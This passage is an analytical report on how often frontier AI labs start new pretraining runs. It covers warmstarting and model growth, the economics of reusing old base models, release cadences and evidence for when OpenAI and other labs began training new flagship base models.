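*When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski and colleagues, 2026) found conditions in which growth does help. The researchers shrank a trained model's parameters to 40% of their values, filled the new positions with zeros and added random noise. Doubling a model's size this way was the most reliable choice, and it worked best with at most 20 tokens per parameter. The advantage fell with larger increases in size or longer training. That is a problem for labs, since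 Apte and colleagues note that some mixture-of-experts models train on more than 30 times that many tokens per active parameter. Mallik and colleagues also say that developers rarely use growth in production.

The strongest result at a larger scale comes from *Beyond Sunk Costs* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025). They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion parameters on about 600 billion tokens. They then doubled its layers and trained it on 300 billion more tokens, and finally doubled its experts and trained it on another 100 billion. The resulting 70-billion-parameter model averaged 64.2% on a set of tests, compared with 58.0% for a model trained from scratch with as much compute as the additional training used.

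That comparison leaves out the compute used to train the original model. In smaller experiments that counted all the compute, Wang and colleagues found that growing a model and training one from scratch gave similar results. Growth did worse when they enlarged the model so late that little of the compute budget remained. So a lab can recover much of the compute it put into an old model, but growth doesn't clearly take less total compute than training a new model from scratch.

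A lab can also convert an ordinary model into a mixture of experts. It makes several copies of the block that holds most of each layer's parameters, and adds a router that learns which copies should process each token. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025) found that this gives the new model a head start, but that a mixture of experts trained from scratch eventually overtakes it. For an original model with 1 billion parameters, the paper's formula predicts that this happens after about 4 billion training tokens, a fifth of the number the Chinchilla rule suggests for a model of that size. For larger models, it happens earlier.

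### What is an old base model worth?

Most of these studies use the same methods for the old and new models, but a real lab would train its new model with newer ones. Suppose it spent C₀ of compute on its old base model and has C₁ available now. If it continues the old model, the result is at best equivalent to a run of C₀ + C₁ with the old methods. If it starts again, the result is equivalent to m × C₁, where m is how much training methods have improved since the old run, counting only those that a lab has to adopt at the start. Starting again is therefore better if

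m > 1 + C₀/C₁

The table uses the earlier working guess that these methods improve 1.5× a year.

| New budget, relative to the old run | Improvement needed to justify starting again | Time that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3× | 33 months |
| Same | 2× | 21 months |
| Twice | 1.5× | 12 months |
| Five times | 1.2× | 5 months |

Frontier training compute grows 5× a year. After a year, a lab that keeps pace would get 20% more from its new budget by continuing the old model, but 50% more by starting again with better methods. If methods improve only 1.24× a year, Patel and Han's figure for recipes alone, the two choices are about equal. A lab with a flat budget should keep its old model for almost two years if methods improve 1.5× a year, and for more than three if they improve 1.24×.

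These figures favor the old model because they count all the compute used to train it. Liew and Kato's results suggest that a lab would get less than the full value of that compute if the model has already had a lot of training. An old model may also be too small for the new budget, in which case the lab would have to enlarge it.

### Old designs and repeated post-training

Growing a model changes its size but keeps its tokeniser and most of its architecture. Li and colleagues used one tokeniser for all 11 years of web pages, and they suggest studying whether models and tokenisers should change together as language changes.

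OpenAI repeatedly changed the architecture and settings of its game-playing system, OpenAI Five, while training it. Afterwards, OpenAI trained a new version from scratch with the final design. The new version needed only 20% as much training and won 98% of its games against the original. OpenAI couldn't have started with the final design, because it worked that design out during the long run. But the result suggests that making many changes during training can greatly increase the training a model needs and still leave it weaker than one trained from scratch.

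A lab that extends its base model also has to repeat post-training, because the assistant it already sells is a separate, post-trained copy that doesn't improve when the base does. The lab could continue pretraining the assistant instead, but the assistant might then forget some of what it learned in post-training, as models forget old data. Repeating post-training means that continuing saves a smaller share of the total compute. In the example with three releases, a shared steady phase saved 40% of the pretraining compute. If post-training the three models took as much compute as pretraining them separately, the saving would be only 20% of the total.

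### How close are labs to continuous training?

Mid-training, which developers often combine with the final decay of the learning rate, is already a limited form of continuous training. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia used a varied mix of data in the first phase of pretraining and a higher-quality mix in the second, then trained it further on long texts. Reinforcement learning can continue for months after that and greatly improve a finished base model, as it probably did between OpenAI's o1 and o3.

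But these later stages usually use much less compute than training the base model did, as Epoch AI estimated for o1 to o3. They also don't change the model's size, architecture or tokeniser. If a lab makes each release from a fresh copy of the same base, the improvements don't accumulate in one model, and all the releases share an ageing base.

A lab that kept a checkpoint from the steady phase of its learning-rate schedule could continue training the base model itself, and the schedule would no longer be much of an obstacle. Whether it should do so depends mainly on how fast its compute budget is growing. While the compute for each new flagship grows severalfold a year, reusing an old base saves too small a share of that compute to make up for the base's older design. If budgets stopped growing, the lab would have good reason to keep training one model for years.

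## How often do labs start new pretraining runs?

The leading labs release products far more often than they pretrain new flagship models. OpenAI released a major model about every five weeks in the first half of 2026, but it has probably produced only four to six flagship base models since March 2023, including GPT-4. Labs rarely announce when a run begins, so outsiders have to infer this from releases, leaks and how the models behave.

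### How often labs release products

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) lists 67 flagship text and reasoning models that seven labs released between 14 March 2023, when GPT-4 and the first Claude came out, and 16 July 2026. The average gap between releases across all seven labs fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in 2026, partly because more labs began releasing models. The gap between releases from any single lab is much longer.

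| Period | All seven labs | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29 days | 103 days | 116 days |
| 2025 | 14 days | 52 days | 55 days |
| January to mid-July 2026 | 8 days | 35 days | 29 days |

The list is missing at least one model. Segreto writes that Meta had released no frontier language model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Adding it would barely change the combined figure for 2026, which is based on 23 releases. Google's gap between releases widened that year, so not every lab was speeding up. Segreto also thinks the latest halving came partly from labs releasing small improvements as they went instead of saving them for an annual flagship, a change they can make only once.

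Release dates depend on more than training. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week after Anthropic's newest model. That timing is weak evidence that OpenAI was responding to a rival, because Anthropic was releasing a model about every 29 days, so roughly a quarter of all dates would have fallen within a week of its latest one. Safety checks can delay the release of a model that already works. In late August 2026, OpenAI's staff were using GPT-6 Astra for research, but its release depended on clearing new safeguards, according to *GPT 6*, a dated log of reports about the model.

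### Signs of a new base model

The most common clue to a new pretraining run is a model's knowledge cut-off, the date of the newest text in its training data. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates it by asking a model about recent events and finding the date when its knowledge ends. A later cut-off suggests a new base model, but a lab can also add recent text to an old base in mid-training. Different bases can also have the same cut-off. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026) gives January 2026 for both Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, although Fable belongs to a higher class of model and presumably has its own base.

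*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the cut-off a developer reports from the "effective" cut-off, inferred from what the model knows. The effective cut-off can differ between sources in the same training data. For example, a model might know the news up to December but know an encyclopedia only as it stood in the spring.

Price is a weaker clue. A larger model costs more to serve, so a sharp price rise may mean a larger base model, but prices also depend on demand and on how much text the model can handle at once.

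GPT-4.1 almost certainly wasn't a new base model, despite its new name and later knowledge cut-off. An OpenAI developer said in a 2025 interview that the full-size version used an older pretrained model with new mid-training and post-training. Separately, researchers found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each picked up the other's preference for a particular animal when trained on strings of numbers the other had written. That kind of transfer normally works only between models that began with the same parameters.

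### OpenAI's flagship bases

This is the most likely sequence for OpenAI, with each base dated by the first product that used it.

| Base | First release | Time since the previous base |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 14 months |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 9.5 months |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 4.4 months |

The average interval is 10.4 months. If each flagship took three months to pretrain, OpenAI was pretraining a flagship only about 29% of the time. Unlike the gaps between products, the intervals don't shrink steadily, and the short final interval is a single case.

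Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) went further in *TPUv7*, a SemiAnalysis article about Google's AI chips. They wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed new frontier model since GPT-4o, 18 months earlier. OpenAI did pretrain GPT-4.5 at full scale and release it in that period, but the model was expensive and OpenAI soon began withdrawing it, so it arguably wasn't widely deployed. The claim is about which base models ended up in popular products. It doesn't mean that OpenAI had stopped pretraining, and the article offers no evidence about what went on inside the company.

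Their claim fits what outsiders have worked out about GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. One test measures how often models correctly say when particular people died, plotted by month of death. The curves for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are similar and dip in the same places, which suggests that OpenAI built all four on one base model and later added newer data.

### Is GPT-5.2 a new base?

GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Its curve looks different from GPT-5.1's, and its published knowledge cut-off and price also changed.

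| Model | Knowledge cut-off | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | $1.25 / $10 |
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | $1.75 / $14 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | $2.50 / $15 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | $5 / $30 |

In *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, Kahn (2025) reports that Aidan Clark, who leads OpenAI's training research, said the company had improved GPT-5.2 in every area, including pretraining, but wouldn't say how. That seems to conflict with The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. Both could be right if OpenAI continued pretraining an existing base for GPT-5.2, since that base wouldn't be "fully retrained". Or GPT-5.2 may have had a new base, smaller than a flagship's, that The Next Web overlooked.

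GPT-5.2 also answered far fewer of the questions about deaths correctly than GPT-5.1 did. A new base model probably explains this better than training it to say "I don't know" more often. OpenAI may have done such training, which would also lower the score, but GPT-5.2 doesn't seem to have declined to answer often enough to explain the whole drop. A badly executed round of mid-training could have much the same effect as a new base model.

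GPT-5.2 came out four weeks after GPT-5.1, but it took longer than that to make. OpenAI told reporters that it had worked on GPT-5.2 for many months, and outside customers had tested it for several weeks, so most of that work must have happened before GPT-5.1 came out. If GPT-5.2 did have a new base, we can therefore infer little about a training run from the time between releases.

### Does GPT-5.5 share GPT-4.5's base?

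Some outside observers have suggested that GPT-5.5 could be GPT-4.5's base with much more reinforcement learning. The AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* estimated that GPT-4.5 was around five times the size of GPT-4o and argued that a reasoning model built on it could be very impressive. OpenAI may not have had enough suitable hardware to do that much reinforcement learning on such a large model until late 2025. GPT-5.5 also costs twice as much as GPT-5.4, which suggests that it is a much larger model.

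The evidence against it is stronger. In March 2026, Sam Altman told employees that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model code-named Spud, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. He expected to have a very strong model within a few weeks, and OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 had finished training around September 2024, so Altman is very unlikely to have meant that run. Tests of what GPT-5.5 knows suggest that its original training data ran to about the end of 2024, which is also too late for GPT-4.5. The published cut-off is December 2025, but OpenAI could have added a year of newer text in mid-training.

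The average interval between flagship bases, from GPT-4 to Astra, depends on how these two disputes come out.

| New bases | Number after GPT-4 | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 | 5 | 8.3 months |
| Only one of them | 4 | 10.4 months |
| Neither | 3 | 13.9 months |

All three averages are many times longer than OpenAI's 35-day gap between products in 2026. If the last reading is right, OpenAI released no new flagship base model in the 18 months between GPT-4.5 and Astra.

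### When did Astra's run start?

Of the recent models, Astra is the least disputed case of a new pretraining run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called Astra's training run its largest so far, with more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. According to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, Clark said that OpenAI had never before pretrained on that many GPUs at the site.

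Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the training time at 90 to 120 days and the cost at $500 million to $1 billion. It gives no source for the training time. The cost isn't separate evidence for that time, because running 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour would cost roughly the same amount.

Astra was already doing research work by 26 August. If its training took about 90 to 120 days, the run started no later than some point between 28 April and 28 May, and earlier if post-training took extra time. News that Spud had finished pretraining came out on 24 March. OpenAI therefore left at most about nine weeks between the two pretraining runs, and they may have overlapped.

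Outsiders can't date a training run by subtracting a standard delay from the model's release date, because the delay varies. GPT-4.5 came out about five months after Epoch AI thinks its training ended, while GPT-5.5 came out about a month after reports that its pretraining had finished.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but had decided on 24 February to use the model internally. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 followed on 9 June, with a data cut-off of January 2026. If they share Mythos Preview's base model, Anthropic must have added the newest text very late, or in an update after the preview, because it can't have pretrained such a large model from scratch between January and late February.

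Planned start dates for flagship runs are rarer, but the recent postponement provides one. Anthropic had meant to start pretraining its next frontier model in November 2026, more than eight months after it began using Mythos Preview. Moving the start to January 2027 lengthens the gap to more than ten months, close to OpenAI's average. However, Anthropic may well have pretrained other base models in between, such as one for Claude Opus 5.

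Google's researchers said they had improved both pretraining and post-training for Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025. Kahn writes that this surprised people who thought labs had largely exhausted the gains from pretraining. The pretraining improvement suggests that Google did a substantial new pretraining run during 2025, but it doesn't show when that run began. Google trained Gemini 3 and all earlier versions entirely on its own chips, called TPUs, so Nvidia's release schedule can't have determined the start date.

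Meta released Muse Spark 368 days after Llama 4. It had previewed a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, alongside Llama 4, but still hadn't released that model a year later. Counting only released models would therefore miss at least one very large training effort at Meta.

Elon Musk said in April 2026 that xAI was training seven models at once. If each took three months and xAI replaced every one as it finished, a new run would start about every 13 days. The seven probably differed a lot in size, and some may have been variants or further training of existing models, so they shouldn't count as seven flagship base models. A lab that does several runs at once can postpone its largest model while it trains smaller ones with the methods it already has.

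### A run with a public start date

Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, is doing its largest training run in public. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced the start on 2 September 2026 and gave 1 December, 90 days later, as the end date for pretraining. Anyone can follow the run on a live tracker.

Marin's model is a mixture of experts that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token, and the plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, training would take about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the compute in the $100 million example. At 35% utilisation, that is two million H100-hours, or about 920 H100s for 90 days, and would cost $5 million at $2.50 an hour. Microsoft used more than twice as much compute for its pretraining run and finished in about three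 weeks. The length of Marin's run therefore depends more on the size of its cluster than on the amount of compute required.

Before the run ended, the team published a prediction of how well the model would do on Paloma, a standard test of how accurately a model predicts text. They based it on runs 300 times smaller. A run with fixed dates can still change its recipe along the way. The team said they would keep improving the model during training, so they expected the final result to be at least as good as the prediction.

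Marin could start because the foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife Lori donated the computing. A project that depends on donated computing has little reason to wait for better methods before using it. Arcee AI's 33-day run used 2,048 B300 GPUs and cost about $20 million, roughly half of the venture capital the company had raised, according to The Decoder. The date of such a company's next run probably depends on when it can raise more money.

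### Do runs start when new clusters open?

Several flagship runs did follow new or much larger clusters, among them those for Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Astra.

GPT-5.5 fits this pattern less well. On 11 March 2026, Altman said that OpenAI was training what he hoped would be the best model in the world at the Stargate site in Abilene. He probably meant reinforcement learning for GPT-5.5, since reports that its pretraining was over appeared less than two weeks later. If so, at least part of the site was working before Astra's run, and OpenAI may have had to finish training GPT-5.5 to free enough of the site's chips for Astra.

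Huang expects OpenAI's next model to need 400,000 GPUs, which could fill the whole Texas site, according to Infobae, but he gave no start date. Suppose Astra's run took 90 to 120 days on 100,000 GPUs and the next run needs four times as much computation. The next run would take 12 to 16 months on 100,000 GPUs, or three to four months on 400,000 of the same GPUs. The larger cluster would save nine to 12 months, so by the rule for sudden jumps, OpenAI should be willing to wait up to that long for it.

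So a lab can have good reason to wait for a cluster, even if the wait is as long as the gaps between OpenAI's flagship base models. A lab that plans to make each flagship several times larger than the last will often have to wait for a cluster to be built, even if it ignores how fast chips and methods are improving.

### Which explanations fit?

Four explanations for the long gaps are plausible, and each would leave different traces.

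| Explanation | What outsiders should see |
|---|---|
| Deliberate timing | A lab has enough chips and a working recipe, but waits for a particular improvement |
| Failed runs | Abandoned models, repairs and second attempts |
| Scarce chips | Runs that follow new capacity, and cuts to other work |
| Better returns from post-training | Many improved products from one base, then a new base when the gains slow |

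If OpenAI simply wanted to finish sooner, deliberate timing doesn't easily explain the 14 months between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. By the rule for sudden jumps, waiting through most of that gap would have made sense only for a run of well over a year, and OpenAI's known flagship runs were much shorter. The gap of two months or less between Spud's pretraining and Astra's would be short enough to be a deliberate wait, but ordinary preparation could also explain it.

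Choosing how often to replace a base model is a different kind of deliberate timing, and it fits the record better. The replacement rule gives an interval of 10.9 months between new bases for a lab that spends $500 million on each one, if new bases cut serving costs by 1.5× a year. OpenAI's average interval is 10.4 months. This is weak support, because other reasonable inputs give intervals from two months to more than 15, so the rule could have matched almost any record.

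Failed or faulty runs account for some of the gap. In late 2025, OpenAI was working on two models code-named Shallotpeat and Garlic, and Garlic included fixes for bugs found during Shallotpeat's pretraining, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Fast-Tracks New ‘Garlic’ AI Model*. OpenAI was therefore pretraining while it had no widely used new flagship base, which counts against the idea that it was just waiting. But Shallotpeat may have been a test meant to find bugs before training a larger model, which would look almost the same to outsiders as a failed product.

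Smaller developers also have false starts. At Arcee, early training runs stalled because some of the model's experts stopped receiving tokens. The team designed a new way to balance the load and, because time was short, added it at the same time as five other fixes. The full run then went smoothly. A released model's training time doesn't include such false starts.

Chip shortages explain some product decisions better than they explain when pretraining began. OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, partly to free computing capacity for Spud. But Spud had already finished pretraining, so the chips would have gone to post-training it or serving it to customers. A shortage at that stage can delay a model's release even if its pretraining started on time. Patel and colleagues identify electricity as the main limit on installing more TPUs at Google, and say that signing up a new data-centre supplier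 often took as long as three years. These constraints could well affect when Google can start a larger run, though Patel and colleagues don't connect them to any particular Gemini model.

The growth of post-training is the explanation that best fits the dates. OpenAI kept improving products built on GPT-4o's base until GPT-5.1 in November 2025, 18 months after GPT-4o came out. Those improvements gave it less reason to replace the base. Post-training explains Astra less well, because Astra arrived only 4.4 months after GPT-5.5. OpenAI had released just one numbered update in between, GPT-5.6, so it had probably not exhausted what post-training could add to the newer base. It more likely started again so soon because a much larger cluster had opened.

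Most of these explanations can be true together. A lab that is getting good results from post-training can wait for a new cluster and fix its pretraining recipe in the meantime. Outsiders can't tell which explanation determined a start date unless they know when the chips became available and when the researchers considered the recipe ready. The GPT-4.5 team started on its new cluster with problems still unsolved, which suggests that the cluster's availability, or impatience, influenced the timing more than a calculated wait for better methods.
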